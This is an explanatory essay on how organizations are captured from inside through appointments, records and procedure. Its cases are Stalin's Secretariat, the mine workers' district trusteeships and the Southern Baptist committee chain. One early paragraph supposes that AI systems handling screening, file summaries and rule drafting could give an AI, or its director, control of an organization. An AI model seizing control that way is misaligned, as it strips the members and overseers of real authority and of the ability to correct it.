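# Taking over organizations from inside through appointments, records and procedure

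## Taking over an organization through its own offices

Administrative capture means gaining control of an existing organization through its appointments, records and procedures, while its name and formal rules stay in place. The best-known case starts with a short notice in Pravda, the newspaper of the Bolsheviks, who had ruled Russia since 1917. *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*, published on 4 April 1922, announced that the party's Central Committee had confirmed a Secretariat with Joseph Stalin as general secretary and Vyacheslav Molotov and Valerian Kuibyshev as its other members. The rest of the notice, which Stalin signed, gave the office's address and reception hours. Callers could come between noon and three, and Stalin would be in on Tuesdays, Fridays and Saturdays.

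In 1922 few people had reason to regard Stalin's new title of general secretary as the headship of the party. According to Boris Souvarine (1978), in *Stalin*, a party secretary carried out the decisions of the leading body, handled the post, filed documents, sent out circulars and supervised his staff. Souvarine thought that the several people who had done the job since 1917 had not encroached on the Central Committee. Yakov Sverdlov was an exception. McNeal and Gregor (1974), in *Resolutions and Decisions of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union*, conclude that until 1919 he and the party's leader, Vladimir Lenin, made its decisions more or less between them. Still, the party charter of August 1922 had no clause on a general secretary, according to Archontology's *USSR*, a reference guide to office-holders. Yet before the end of the year Lenin was dictating a warning that Stalin had "concentrated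 immense power in his hands".

The people an organization formally answers to, such as members, delegates, shareholders or voters, are its principals. In an administrative capture they keep all their rights, including the right to vote, to receive reports and, on paper, to dismiss the leadership. But their votes decide little, because someone else now controls one or more of appointments, records and procedure. A person who controls appointments can fill posts with people who owe him their jobs, including some posts that carry a vote on the leadership. If he controls the files, minutes and reports, he can determine what the principals know when they decide. If he controls procedure, he can determine what comes to a vote, when, and against what alternative. A capture is hard to spot while it is happening because all of this is ordinary office work. A transfer order, for example, can be good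 management or a step towards control.

Organizations now give some of this work to AI systems, which screen job candidates, summarize files and draft rules. If such work once gave an official control of a ruling party, it might also give an AI system, or whoever directs one, control of an organization.

Capture differs from the more familiar ways of taking over, which are coups, purchases and open elections. A coup uses force or the threat of it and openly breaks the existing rules. The Bolsheviks took the Russian state that way in November 1917, and the other socialist parties immediately condemned it as a military coup. In a purchase, the buyer pays the owners for control, and the owners know that they have sold it. In an open election, the winner's rivals were free to campaign and voters could have chosen one of them. Capture is hardest to distinguish from an open election, since captured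 organizations hold elections too, sometimes with an honest count. If the winner already controlled who could vote, or what they could vote on, the election confirmed a result that somebody had secured earlier by other means.

### Why staff gain power over the people they serve

Officials are in the building every day, while the people they answer to are not. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the classic account of the consequences. His model of bureaucracy, which his widow published in 1921–22, centers on a hierarchical, rule-bound and professional body of officials with a specific competence, as Sager and Rosser (2021) summarize it in *Weberian Bureaucracy*. The passage that Hurst (2019) reprints in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* lists the parts: fixed areas of responsibility, graded offices, written files, expert training, full-time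 work, and general rules that officials learn as a technical skill. Nearly every item is something that officials have and their principals lack. Ministers and delegates come and go, while the files and the officials who can find things in them stay.

In an essay that Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills translated for *From Max Weber* (1946), Weber argued that officials protect their advantage over politicians by keeping what they know and intend secret, so the politician nominally in charge is an amateur facing experts. He wrote that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance" (quoted in Beetham's *Bureaucracy*, 1997), and attributed this to bureaucracy's unique capacity for handling complex administration.

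Weber's account explains how a staff can come to dominate its masters, but not how one official comes to dominate the others, who have files and training too. His model official also stays inside his own jurisdiction, and Weber says that a higher office does not normally take over the business of a lower one. The Bolshevik party in which Stalin held office did not work this way. At its congress in the spring of 1922, Lenin complained that the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the party, had been made to decide whether to buy tinned meat from a French exporter.

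Robert Michels, a sociologist who had belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, asked why even parties devoted to equality end up under a few leaders. He answered in *Political Parties* (1911), from which *Oligarchy* (1970) reprints the main passages. He argued that ten thousand members cannot meet, and could not all hear a speaker if they did, so they send delegates. The delegates' work grows complicated and requires skill in law, accounts and public speaking, so the party begins to pay and train people to do it. Michels followed students of the German party's training school in Berlin. Of 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it directly after the course, and 40 went back to manual labour. Ordinary members have jobs of their own and only summary reports to go on.

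By this stage the leaders are hard to remove, even if nobody planned it. The party has no trained substitute, and dismissing a respected figure would discredit it in public. Michels collected cases in which leaders exploited this by offering to resign. In 1864 Vahlteich, a member of the General Association of German Workers, proposed a change to its rules. Ferdinand Lassalle, the president, replied that the association must either protect him from such friction or lose him, and it expelled Vahlteich. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats in a quarrel with their own rank and file over the general strike, and the voters re-elected all but three of them.

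Michels wrote that deputies trained in parliament were "past masters in the art of controlling meetings". They could get a hostile majority to vote their way or fall silent by phrasing a question ambiguously, moving a motion at the right moment or burying a simple matter in technicalities. In some districts of the German party the leaders took turns nominating one another as congress delegates, and the members rarely objected or even noticed.

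Michels called the result a law: "Who says organization, says oligarchy." That is probably too strong. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticizes him but still accepts that professional functionaries tend to dominate large parties. His examples can support no more than a tendency, since most of them come from the socialist movement he knew. The bigger gap here is that he explains why leaders last but says much less about which leader wins. He ranks force of will first among a leader's qualities, followed by knowledge and conviction, but says the masses value oratory above all and have only disdain for a man who speaks little and works hard. By that reasoning, the famous speakers of the Russian revolution should have had the advantage over Stalin. According to Souvarine, hardly anyone outside the top party circles knew Stalin's name when Lenin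 died in 1924, and within five years he had removed from power the five other men singled out in Lenin's last notes.

Weber's officials and Michels's leaders drift into power. The people in Philip Selznick's *The Organizational Weapon*, first published in 1952, go after it on purpose. Selznick, an American sociologist, studied how communist parties tried to take control of unions and other voluntary associations from within. At the centre of the book is what he called the combat party, a small body of trained and disciplined members who do not argue over aims. As Herbert Blumer, in *Review of The Organizational Weapon*, sets out the analysis, such a party has to do four things to a target organization:

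1. get access to it;
2. neutralize rival groups that are also trying to lead it;
3. make its own hold on posts legitimate, so that the members accept it as proper authority;
4. mobilize the captured body for the party's purposes.

Members of a faction form small concealed groups inside the target organization, take up its stated aims more vigorously than anyone else, run for its offices and discredit the officers who stand in the way. Unlike mere infiltration, this kind of takeover requires legitimacy. A faction that holds the secretary's post by a proper vote can give instructions in the organization's name, and ordinary members who would never take orders from the faction will follow them.

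Blumer admired Selznick's book but thought its one weakness was that it paid too little attention to the many attempts that failed. This is a serious omission, because without the failures we can't tell which tactics worked and which were merely present when a weak organization fell. The evidence may also overrepresent successes, because Selznick drew on official investigations and hearings (and, Blumer thought, on government security files), which are more likely to cover the unions that communists captured than those where they failed. The book is also about capture by a group that starts outside. Somebody who already holds the secretary's office has access and a legitimate post from the first day, and needs only to deal with his rivals and put the organization to use.

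### The Bolshevik party on paper

In April 1922 the party still operated under the Rules it had adopted in December 1919. They were based on democratic centralism, which meant that members elected the bodies above them and could argue freely until a decision was made, after which everyone had to carry it out. The Rules organized the party by territory, starting with the cell, a group of at least three members in a workplace, village or army unit.

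| Level | Who met | Whom they elected | Whose approval the organization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Its members | A bureau of three | The county or city committee |
| Rural district (*volost*) | All members, monthly | A committee of three to five, and delegates to higher conferences | The county committee, with the province's consent |
| County (*uezd*) | A conference, at least every three months | A committee of five to nine | The provincial committee, with consent from above |
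| Province (*guberniia*) | A conference, every three months | A provincial committee | The Central Committee, or a regional committee with its consent |
| Whole country | The Congress, yearly | The Central Committee | None |

Provincial and regional conferences chose most of the delegates to the Congress, the party's highest organ under its Rules. The Congress of 1922 lasted a week, had 520 voting delegates and elected a Central Committee of 27 full members. The Central Committee then set up three smaller bodies. The Political Bureau, or Politburo, dealt with political questions. The Organizational Bureau, or Orgburo, directed organizational work. The Secretariat handled staffing and correspondence and carried out decisions, under a secretary who also sat on the Orgburo.

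On paper, authority flowed upwards from the members, but indirectly. An ordinary member voted only for delegates to a conference. The conference chose delegates to the Congress, the Congress chose the Central Committee, and the Central Committee named the general secretary.

The last column of the table shows authority running the other way, from higher bodies to lower ones. Every local organization needed approval from the level above. The Central Committee also allocated "party funds and personnel" across the country, and higher bodies could punish a disobedient organization by dissolving it or appointing a provisional committee over it. The Rules already provided for authority in both directions before Stalin took office, so he did not have to add anything to them.

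The formal ranking also did not match the way the party worked. The Rules called for at least two full meetings of the Central Committee a month, or at least eight between September and December 1921, but McNeal and Gregor counted only five in the party's bulletin. Over the same four months the Politburo met 44 times and the Orgburo, which dealt with organization and posts, met 63 times. The party stopped publishing these figures after January 1922. McNeal and Gregor are openly hostile to Lenin, so their judgements need to be read with caution, but the figures come from the party itself.

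The Communist Party's smaller governing bodies shared members. When Stalin became general secretary, he already sat on the Politburo and the Orgburo and ran two government ministries. At the 1922 party congress, the economist Yevgeny Preobrazhensky asked whether any one man could do so much. Lenin defended the arrangement by saying the party was short of people.

The party had also begun to replace elections with appointments. Samara province was a stronghold of the Workers' Opposition, a faction that the party had banned the year before. The provincial committee, not the provincial conference, chose the province's fifty or so delegates to the 1922 Congress. The Central Committee had allowed this, and the reason given in the Congress's credentials report was "objective conditions" in Samara. The same Congress then let the Central Committee authorize other provinces to choose delegates without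 an election.

In August 1922 the party adopted new Rules that required the next higher body to approve the secretaries of provincial and county committees. According to Lewis Siegelbaum's *Communist Party Building*, secretaries at every level came in practice to hold their posts on a "recommendation" from the level above, with the Secretariat at the top.

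## Control of appointments: Stalin's Secretariat, 1922–1927

The practice of "recommending" local secretaries began as an emergency measure during the civil war, when the Bolsheviks had many more posts than capable people to fill them. If a town had nobody fit to be party secretary, Moscow sent someone. The party's statutes still required an election, so the local members held one and "quite predictably" chose the newcomer, as Lewin writes in *Rebuilding the Soviet nomenklatura 1945-1948* (2003). Lewin thinks that at first nobody meant to do away with elections. But the practice continued after the emergency ended, and elections of top local officials began to wither.

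Appointment power is the power to choose, transfer, promote or remove office-holders. The Secretariat already had a good deal of this power when Stalin took over in April 1922, and its staff had grown from about 30 in 1919 to about 600 in 1921. Over the next eighteen months, he and his deputies made the use of this power routine.

### How the Secretariat filled a post

A department called Uchraspred, from the Russian words for registration and distribution, handled the routine work. It kept records on party officials and assigned them to jobs. In 1922 it made 10,351 assignments, or about 28 a day, according to Lewin. In 1923 it made 6,088 from January to March and 12,227 from May to December.

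Provinces often needed a new party secretary because of a local feud. Harris (2017), in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, drew on the party's archives in Moscow and local files from Ukraine and the Urals, and found constant feuding. Party committees fought the executives of local soviets (councils), or district officials fought provincial ones, until work stopped. Most of these quarrels were personality clashes made worse by unclear responsibilities. The preferred remedy was to transfer the quarrelling officials elsewhere.

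A transfer ended the feud, opened a post for somebody new, and cut the departing official off from any following he had built up. Officials could be transferred for quarrelling over offices or for trying to oppose the Central Committee, and nobody could tell which from the order.

Next the department looked for a candidate. At the party's Twelfth Congress, in April 1923, Stalin told the delegates that he wanted officials who understood directives, could "accept them as their very own" and knew how to carry them out. He added that the department had to study every nominee in minute detail. To Lewin, this speech marked the end of the party as a decision-making body, because officials were to carry out policies that somebody else had chosen. The speech also implied that officials were at fault when a policy failed.

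The name then went up for approval, to a level that depended on the rank of the post. By 1926 a nomination to one of the top posts passed through the Secretariat and the Orgburo before the Politburo made the final decision. For less important posts the department's own approval was enough. Stalin's colleagues on the Politburo could therefore reject a candidate for a top post, but the candidates they considered had come through his office.

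Once approved, the official collected a travel pass and left for the province, where the local party elected him. Until August 1922 its members could in principle elect somebody else and keep him. The approval rule of that month gave the centre a second chance to block a candidate it did not want. If the local organization objected to Moscow's nominee, its appeal went to the same office that had nominated him, where one of the Central Committee's secretaries or the head of Uchraspred decided it.

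Elections of this kind became a formality and stayed one. *Nomenklatura* (1969), a study of the system in the 1960s, cites a party journal's figures for the 350,000 primary organizations that had succeeded the old cells. Their members had rejected 534 candidates for secretary, about one for every 650 organizations.

Once the secretaries were in place, instructors from Moscow visited them. *The Origins of the Stalinist Bureaucracy* (Podsheldolkin, 1991), which draws on the party's secret archives, reports that the Secretariat sent out a document on the instructors, written by Molotov, on 6 June 1922, twelve days after Lenin's first stroke. It gave them broad rights over the election of local party bodies and made them answerable to the Secretariat's staff. During 1922 they inspected more than two-thirds of the regional organizations. Officially they had no power to decide anything, but Podsheldolkin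 found practically no case in which a regional committee rejected their main proposals.

In July the Secretariat added an Organization Department under Lazar Kaganovich, an associate of Stalin. It vetted local parties, and their secretaries were now summoned to account for themselves. The Central Committee also set up provincial bureaus alongside the elected provincial committees. The party's 1921 Congress had wanted such bureaus to answer to the committees, but the Central Committee appointed the bureaus' members itself and made them answer only to Moscow.

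Kuibyshev, one of the two secretaries under Stalin, described the result openly in a report on party work in 1922. He wrote that selection increasingly came before each important nomination, and he counted the election of provincial secretaries as a nomination. The party could now name even the secretaries of cells.

### The list of reserved posts

Filling thousands of jobs one at a time was hard to plan, so the party drew up lists of posts. Nobody could fill a post on one of these lists, known as the nomenklatura, without the approval of a given party body. The Twelfth Congress had asked the Central Committee to choose leading people for the soviets, the economy and the cooperatives as well as for the party, and in mid-1923 a commission under Molotov and Kaganovich drafted a resolution on how to do it.

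The Central Committee revised the lists in November 1925 and never published them. Posts on List No. 1 needed the Central Committee's final approval, and posts on List No. 2 needed the approval of its personnel department. By Lewin's figures for mid-1926, the first list had 641 top positions in party and state, and an accompanying list had 894 more on boards and in offices that were elective on paper. More than half of these 1,535 posts were therefore supposed to be filled by election. They included leading positions in the Communist youth league and the trade unions. The lists also covered the Supreme Court, the army's chief of staff, the editors of the central newspapers and the party secretariats of Moscow and Leningrad.

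From 16 November 1925 every regional committee had to draw up a similar list for its own area. A regional secretary who needed Moscow's approval to hold his own post now controlled a set of posts himself. The heads of large agencies disliked losing control over their staff. Two senior economic administrators, Bogdanov and Piatakov, disputed the scope of the central lists and asked for more say over nominations in their field, though neither objected to the principle. By 1946 the Central Committee's lists covered more than 41,000 jobs.

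The dates matter in explaining Stalin's rise because his first big contest with an organized opposition came in the winter of 1923–24, when the formal lists were still taking shape. The Secretariat was then working mainly through recommendations, instructors and transfers.

### Pay, rations and rest homes

Party posts were also well paid. On 31 July 1922 the Orgburo approved a document on improving the living conditions of party officials. According to Podsheldolkin, it set monthly pay at no less than 30 roubles for the secretary of a factory or village cell and 43 for a regional secretary or a member of the Central Committee. The average monthly wage in the country was 6 roubles 88 kopeks. Officials could claim an extra 50 per cent for a family of three and another 50 per cent for extra work, which could bring a regional secretary's pay to 86 roubles, more than twelve times the average.

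Officials also received food rations. In the summer of 1922, a year of famine, the monthly ration in the central offices included 12 kilograms of meat, 4.8 of rice and 1.2 of sugar. Regional officials got much less, with 4.6 kilograms of meat or fish, 400 grams of sugar, 162 cigarettes and three boxes of matches. Central officials and their families also had free housing, clothes and medical care, and some posts came with personal transport.

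The most senior officials spent one to three months a year in rest homes, some of which were abroad, and generally took their families and doctors along at the party's expense. In May 1922 the Secretariat allowed each traveller 100 to 150 gold roubles for the journey, 100 for the first month's lodging and 100 for small expenses. It decided on each trip individually. When a commission under the health minister, Nikolai Semashko, proposed replacing two foreign rest homes with cheaper ones in the Crimea, the Orgburo refused. In the summer of 1922 the party was supporting 15,325 officials, or 74,470 people including their families.

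Podsheldolkin calls all this bribery, directed by the Secretariat and therefore by Stalin, but his figures support a narrower claim. Salaries and rations went with rank, so Stalin's critics got them as well as his friends, and Podsheldolkin says that communists in economic agencies and soviets earned roughly the same basic wage. The scheme gave every official a strong reason to keep his post, and so to stay on good terms with whoever could take it away. Only the trips, which the Secretariat granted one by one, let Stalin's office favour one official over another.

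### How many secretaries owed their posts to Moscow

Preobrazhensky, the economist who had questioned how many jobs Stalin held the year before, told the Twelfth Congress that about 30 percent of the secretaries held their posts on the Central Committee's recommendation. He said he did not know how far the process had gone.

Between the summer of 1922 and the autumn of 1923, 191 people served as secretaries of provincial committees. Podsheldolkin later estimated from secret statistics that local parties had elected only 97 of them, and that the other 94, or 49 percent, had got their posts by recommendation or direct appointment.

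The two figures differ partly because Podsheldolkin's period runs about six months past the Congress and he also counted people whom Moscow had appointed outright. The extra months include the summer of 1923, when, by his account, there was a massive reshuffle of local officials. Both figures are uncertain. Podsheldolkin offers his as an opinion and does not list the names, and some of the 97 may also have been Moscow's candidates, given what Kuibyshev wrote about selection before elections. So probably no more than 97 won a free vote.

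Even Preobrazhensky's lower figure is large. The provinces sent most of the delegates to the Congress, and by 1923 provincial secretaries who owed their posts to Moscow were common.

### Lenin's warning and the Declaration of the 46

Lenin's stroke in May 1922 had partly paralysed his right arm, and he spent the summer at Gorki, outside Moscow, taking hardly any part in politics until October. In his warning of late December he also doubted that Stalin would always use his power with enough caution. In early January 1923 he added a proposal to remove Stalin from the post, on the ground that he was too rude. (Podsheldolkin dates the proposal to December as well.)

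Podsheldolkin thinks the Secretariat's measures of that summer and autumn prompted Lenin's warning. That is plausible, but he infers it from the timing. Lenin proposed a more patient and considerate general secretary, who would have inherited the same control over appointments. Harris sees no division between Lenin and Stalin on centralizing the party.

Criticism of the appointments system reached the Politburo in October 1923. Leon Trotsky, a Politburo member who had led the Red Army in the civil war, attacked the Politburo's majority in a letter of 8 October. A week later, Preobrazhensky, Breslav, Serebriakov and 43 other party members sent the Politburo a secret letter, the *Declaration of the 46* (1923). Trotsky's name is not on it, although Harris names him as its lead signatory. Preobrazhensky and Serebriakov had both been secretaries of the Central Committee in 1920–21, so they knew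 the Secretariat from experience.

Much of the letter is about the economy, which was suffering from unpaid wages, unsold goods and a currency in danger of collapse. The signatories blamed the leadership, which they thought was failing because it picked officials who suited the views of a narrow circle. The party, they wrote, was dividing into a "secretarial hierarchy" and "laymen". The hierarchy chose the delegates to conferences and congresses, when it should have been the other way round. Members with doubts about a directive were afraid to mention them at meetings, or even in private unless they trusted the listener not to talk. The signatories argued that an apparatus of hand-picked officials works smoothly in normal times but fails in a crisis.

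The signatories had helped to bring this about, as some of them acknowledged. After the change of economic policy in 1921 and Lenin's illness, they had accepted a dictatorship within the party as a temporary measure. They now asked for a conference of the Central Committee with leading party workers, including some who disagreed with the majority.

Several people signed with reservations. Andrei Bubnov, the head of the Central Committee's agitation department, disagreed with parts of the description of party life. Mikhail Boguslavsky, the deputy chairman of the Moscow soviet, thought it somewhat exaggerated. F. Dudnik had doubts about the economic section but found "a significant portion of truth" in what the letter said about the party.

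The signatories were on the losing side of a policy quarrel, so their description of the party needs some caution. They were well placed to know, though, since they included deputy ministers, newspaper editors and the commander of the Moscow military district. Hardly any were local party secretaries. According to the career notes published with the text, only one, Puzakov of Kursk, had been secretary of a regional committee since Stalin took office. The secretaries may have been largely absent because they were Stalin's loyal followers or simply because they did not want to face an election, and historians still disagree about which it was.

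### The circular flow of power

The American historian Robert Daniels gave the classic argument for dependence. In *The Secretariat and the Local Organizations in the Russian Communist Party, 1921-1923* (Daniels, 1957), he worked mainly from congress minutes and the Central Committee's printed bulletin, since the party's archives were closed. The mechanism that later historians took from this line of argument is the circular flow of power:

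1. The general secretary's office places local secretaries and keeps them in their posts.
2. The secretaries decide who goes to the party's conferences and, through them, to the Congress.
3. The Congress elects the Central Committee.
4. The Central Committee keeps the general secretary in office, and he goes on placing secretaries.

Control through appointments works without ballot fraud as long as local conferences vote for the delegates their secretaries put forward. In *Stalin as General Secretary*, Harris (2009) describes the usual account as an exchange in which Stalin gave the secretaries security of tenure and they voted for him at congresses.

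The circle works only if the secretary needs his patron. Daniels saw this dependence forming in 1921, a year before Stalin's appointment, when the party's Tenth Congress issued detailed instructions for examining, recommending and promoting officials. In a passage that *Nomenklatura* quotes, Daniels wrote that the people who rose this way owed "their political existence to the Secretariat" and could hardly be anything but "its willing creatures", even though the instructions looked like an attempt to bring in new people.

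That last step is an inference. Daniels could learn from printed reports how many officials had moved and under what rules, but probably not why the staff had picked one person over another or how that person felt about it afterwards. The explanation also has a partisan history. The 46 described the same circle in 1923, as they were losing to it, and Harris cites Trotsky's 1940 biography of Stalin as a source of the standard account.

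### What Harris found in the files

After the archives opened in 1991, Harris searched the Central Committee's records for evidence that Stalin had packed the party with his own people. He found that the Secretariat could barely keep up with its work.

The party had about 20,000 members in February 1917, many of them well-educated professional revolutionaries. By the middle of the 1920s it had more than 500,000, with much less schooling on average. As general secretary, Stalin had to set up basic membership records, find officials for a fast-growing network of regional organizations and teach them to run an office. According to Harris, the Secretariat's papers show that for the most part it assigned people "completely blindly". Its staff knew too little about the people they posted to sort them by loyalty to Stalin, and Harris reports very little archival evidence that they tried.

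The remark about blind assignment comes from a document that Harris's earlier chapter dates to early 1927, when the struggle for the leadership was nearly over. Lewin reports similar complaints from a meeting of the department in December 1926. Tens of thousands of people had been waiting in its corridors for appointments, travel passes or instructions, and party members compared the place to a labour exchange and a transit depot. One speaker complained that in just two years the department had moved almost the whole pool of activists from place to place. This evidence is late, but the staff probably knew the people they assigned no better in 1922 and 1923, when the record-keeping was newer and they were already making thousands of assignments.

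Harris argues that Stalin had not chosen the secretaries for their loyalty, and that they supported him because his opponents threatened their jobs. In the *New Course* articles of December 1923, Trotsky demanded that members elect all party committees and called for an end to *naznachenstvo*, the power of the party's personnel departments to assign officials. He argued that orders from above were stifling discussion and keeping the leadership from correcting its mistakes.

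These proposals looked disastrous to a provincial secretary. His members were barely literate and prone to feuds, he had few experienced officials, and the local economy had only just begun to recover. Stalin and the rest of the Politburo majority replied that they accepted elections in principle but could not hold them in every committee each time under current conditions. Secretaries across the country agreed with them, and the opposition lost the delegate elections that winter.

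In this account the Secretariat helped Stalin mainly by telling him what officials wanted. In *Joseph Stalin*, the introduction to the book that contains Harris's chapter, Davies and Harris write that Stalin encouraged officials' distaste for party democracy and used it to harass his rivals and limit the spread of their ideas. Many officials voted for him because they felt he served their interests. They were less sure when he imposed the impossible targets of the First Five-Year Plan at the end of the decade, but by then they had helped destroy party democracy, and with it any chance of questioning the official line.

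Harris emphasizes different motives in his two accounts. In the chapter, as the introduction summarizes it, the officials are acting in their own interest. In the 2017 article they are mostly worried about keeping local government running, and Harris takes seriously their belief that elections were premature. These motives are hard to tell apart in local files, because a secretary who only wanted to keep his job would also have written to Moscow that elections would wreck the province.

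### How far the two accounts fit together

The argument continued after the archives opened. Harris counts Stephen Kotkin's 2014 biography among the works that still attribute Stalin's rise to his power over appointments. He also lists the Russian historian Oleg Khlevniuk among those who give Stalin's ambition and control of the party machine the central role in creating the dictatorship.

Rees's view in *Leaders and Their Institutions* is closer to Harris's. He concluded from the archives that the role of the Secretariat and the Orgburo "may have been exaggerated". His evidence is that from 1929 Stalin never attended their formal meetings and left them to Molotov and later Kaganovich. This is weak evidence about the earlier years, since by 1929 Stalin had already beaten his rivals and could safely delegate.

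According to Rees, well-informed people saw Stalin as the favourite to succeed Lenin, a skilled political fighter with an enormous capacity for administrative work. The general public may hardly have known his name, as Souvarine says, but it did not choose the delegates. Ambitious officials therefore had a reason to side with Stalin even if they owed him nothing, because he looked likely to win.

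Harris's evidence is strong against the idea that Stalin filled the whole party with personal followers, but weaker against the idea that he took care over a few key posts. The department made nearly 29,000 assignments in 1922 and 1923, and the 191 provincial secretaries in Podsheldolkin's count equal less than one percent of that number. An office can lose track of thousands of junior officials and still look closely at 191 people. Podsheldolkin believed that Stalin's office did so and imposed men personally loyal to Stalin, but his figures show only how the secretaries got their posts, not whom they supported.

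Searching the files for loyalty tests may also miss how selection worked. Stalin said publicly that he wanted officials who took directives as their own. While he belonged to the Politburo majority, supporting the Central Committee's line meant supporting him. The staff could therefore build up his support by favoring people who followed the line, without recording loyalty to him in anyone's file.

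Harris's explanation also relies on appointments more than it first appears to. Secretaries feared elections because they might lose them, and those whom Moscow had sent to places where they knew nobody had the most to fear. Every outsider the Secretariat sent to a province, even one it knew nothing about, was another local leader who needed protection from his own members. Frequent transfers had a similar effect because they left secretaries little time to win the local support they needed to survive a real vote. The circular flow of power could therefore work even if Stalin had not chosen secretaries for their loyalty to him.

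This would explain why Davies and Harris, who reject the story of a personal following, still write that machine politics played a crucial role in Stalin's victory. The Commissariat of Nationalities, the ministry Stalin had run since 1917, did not place the party's secretaries. Jeremy Smith's chapter in the same book finds that it did not give him an adequate power base, which also fits this explanation.

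The link between appointment and dependence has not yet been adequately tested here. If it is real, the 94 secretaries who were recommended or appointed should have backed Stalin more solidly in the winter of 1923–24 than the 97 whom local parties had elected. If the two groups backed him equally, a shared dislike of elections, or a shared guess about who would win, would be enough to explain their support. Podsheldolkin's count does not include how they voted.

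Stalin's colleagues could check him by refusing his nominations for the top posts. Two Politburo members, Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev, backed him at first, and Kamenev had proposed him as general secretary in April 1922. At the Fourteenth Congress in December 1925, Kamenev complained that the Secretariat had risen above the Politburo and was in practice deciding policy. Most of the delegates had come up through provincial organizations whose secretaries needed the approval of Stalin's office.

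## Appointing the people who choose you: a union, a church and company boards

John L. Lewis, who led the United Mine Workers of America from 1920 to 1960, gained control over the union's districts much like the control Stalin's office had over the provinces, but in a country with competing parties and independent courts. The courts ended this arrangement only twelve years after he retired.

### The mine workers' districts

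Miners founded the union in 1890 with three levels. Local unions belonged to districts, and districts belonged to the International Union, which also had members in Canada. Each district elected its own officers and could negotiate its own contracts with coal companies.

Lewis used trusteeship, in which the national union runs a local or district union directly and replaces its elected officers with appointed ones. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ended the practice in *Hodgson v. United Mine Workers of America* (1972), and its ruling gives the history of seven districts. In June 1923 the international president appointed the president and secretary-treasurer of District 4, in the coke fields of Pennsylvania. Its members had still not elected anyone to those offices when the court ruled almost 49 years later. District 17, in West Virginia, lost its elections in June 1924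 and had not regained them by the time of the ruling.

At the time of these first appointments, the union's constitution did not expressly let the president dissolve a district's government. A convention added this power in 1930, much as the Bolsheviks wrote the approval of secretaries into their Rules after several years of "recommending" them. The president could now revoke a district's charter and set up a provisional government there. Officers he deposed could appeal to the International Executive Board and then to the next convention, but everyone had to obey him in the meantime.

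The union's leaders had a reasonable case for doing this. Coal was in a depression in the 1920s, and the mine owners played the districts off against one another, so wages could not settle anywhere. To get an industry-wide contract, the union had to bargain as one body. District 6, in Ohio, even asked for provisional status in 1930. According to the court, everyone understood that the districts would get their autonomy back when the industry was stable again. The industry recovered and the union won its national contracts, but its leaders then decided that the union worked better with the districts under their control and turned down every request to restore elections.

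By 1972 the union had 23 districts in the United States. Members elected all the officers in four of them, and all but the president and the secretary-treasurer in two more. In the other 17, the international president appointed the officers, subject to the Executive Board's approval.

The Board was therefore supposed to check the president both when he appointed officers and when somebody appealed against a revoked charter. But each district had a representative on the Board, and until 1960 the president appointed those from provisional districts. If provisional districts were already as common in the 1950s as in 1972, he had picked most of the district representatives who would hear an appeal against him. After 1960 the union's conventions elected these representatives from names put forward by a nominating committee, which the president appointed.

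This circle was less complete than Stalin's because the miners elected their president directly. In 1926 John Brophy, the president of District 2 in central Pennsylvania, ran against Lewis on a program of nationalizing the mines. Brophy lost, and Lewis never faced another major challenger. This was probably partly because the presidents of provisional districts owed their jobs to Lewis, whereas Brophy had risen through his own district. Lewis's success in winning contracts must have discouraged rivals too.

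### Eighteen months, in law and in practice

In 1959 Congress passed the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act, usually called the Landrum–Griffin Act. It allowed trusteeships only for certain purposes, such as correcting corruption, making sure the union carried out its contracts, or restoring democratic procedures. The last purpose listed, "otherwise carrying out the legitimate objects" of the union, could cover nearly anything.

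The time limit was stricter. For the first 18 months, courts would presume that a trusteeship was valid if the union had followed its own constitution and held a fair hearing, so a union could still take over a district quickly in an emergency. After that, courts would presume the trusteeship invalid unless the union showed by "clear and convincing proof" that it was still necessary.

The Act also required a national union to report each trusteeship, and the reasons for it, to the Secretary of Labor within 30 days and again every six months, according to the text in the Association for Union Democracy's *Title III — Trusteeships*. A member could complain to the Secretary, who had to investigate and could sue without naming the member.

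Enforcement was slow. The Secretary sued the mine workers over seven districts in December 1964, after members in each had complained. His department had weakened the case in 1962 by ruling that a district created without autonomy was not in trusteeship. It dropped this interpretation only in February 1970, after the Justice Department warned that the interpretation would be a serious obstacle in court.

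The union argued that it had rebuilt itself in the 1930s as a two-level organization, in which the districts were administrative arms of the national office and had no autonomy to lose. Judge Waddy called the argument "specious" in his ruling of 24 May 1972. The districts had their own offices, staff and bank accounts, and they settled grievances and organized non-union mines. Most had also obtained tax exemptions on the ground that they were labor organizations. District 4, for example, had fifty local unions, about 8,500 members and $40,285 in its checking account. Waddy found no proof that any of the trusteeships was still necessary.

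His order of 29 September 1972 required meetings to adopt new district constitutions and secret-ballot elections supervised by the Secretary. It also forbade the union to redraw district boundaries without the members' approval. In March 1969 the union had merged three districts into a new provisional one. One of the three, District 9, had elected its own officers until then.

The union appealed and lost. In *Brennan v. United Mine Workers of America* (1973), the D.C. Circuit justified the sweeping order by the "inevitable atrophy of democratic principles and procedures" over decades of trusteeship. A reform candidate, Arnold Miller, had won the national presidency in a government-supervised election in December 1972. By the time the court ruled, the union and the members who had joined the suit against it were taking the same position, and the members' former lawyers were asking to represent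 the union. It had taken more than twelve years to apply the 18-month limit to these districts.

### The Southern Baptist presidency

Lewis's union had to write its rule, but the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, already had one. A group of conservative members realized they could use it. They thought the denomination's seminaries had drifted away from the Bible and that complaining about individual professors had changed little.

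The chain of appointments runs as follows:

1. Local churches send delegates, called messengers, to an annual meeting, where they elect a president.
2. The president appoints a Committee on Committees.
3. This committee nominates a Committee on Nominations, and the messengers vote on it at the next annual meeting.
4. The Committee on Nominations proposes trustees for the seminaries, mission boards and other agencies, and the messengers vote on them a year later.
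5. The trustees choose the heads of those institutions, who oversee the staff.

The messengers elect the president and vote on the Committee on Nominations and the trustees, but have no vote on the Committee on Committees. According to the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proceedings* (1990), the chair announced that committee's members as listed in the printed bulletin, and the meeting went straight on to a talk on the year's theme.

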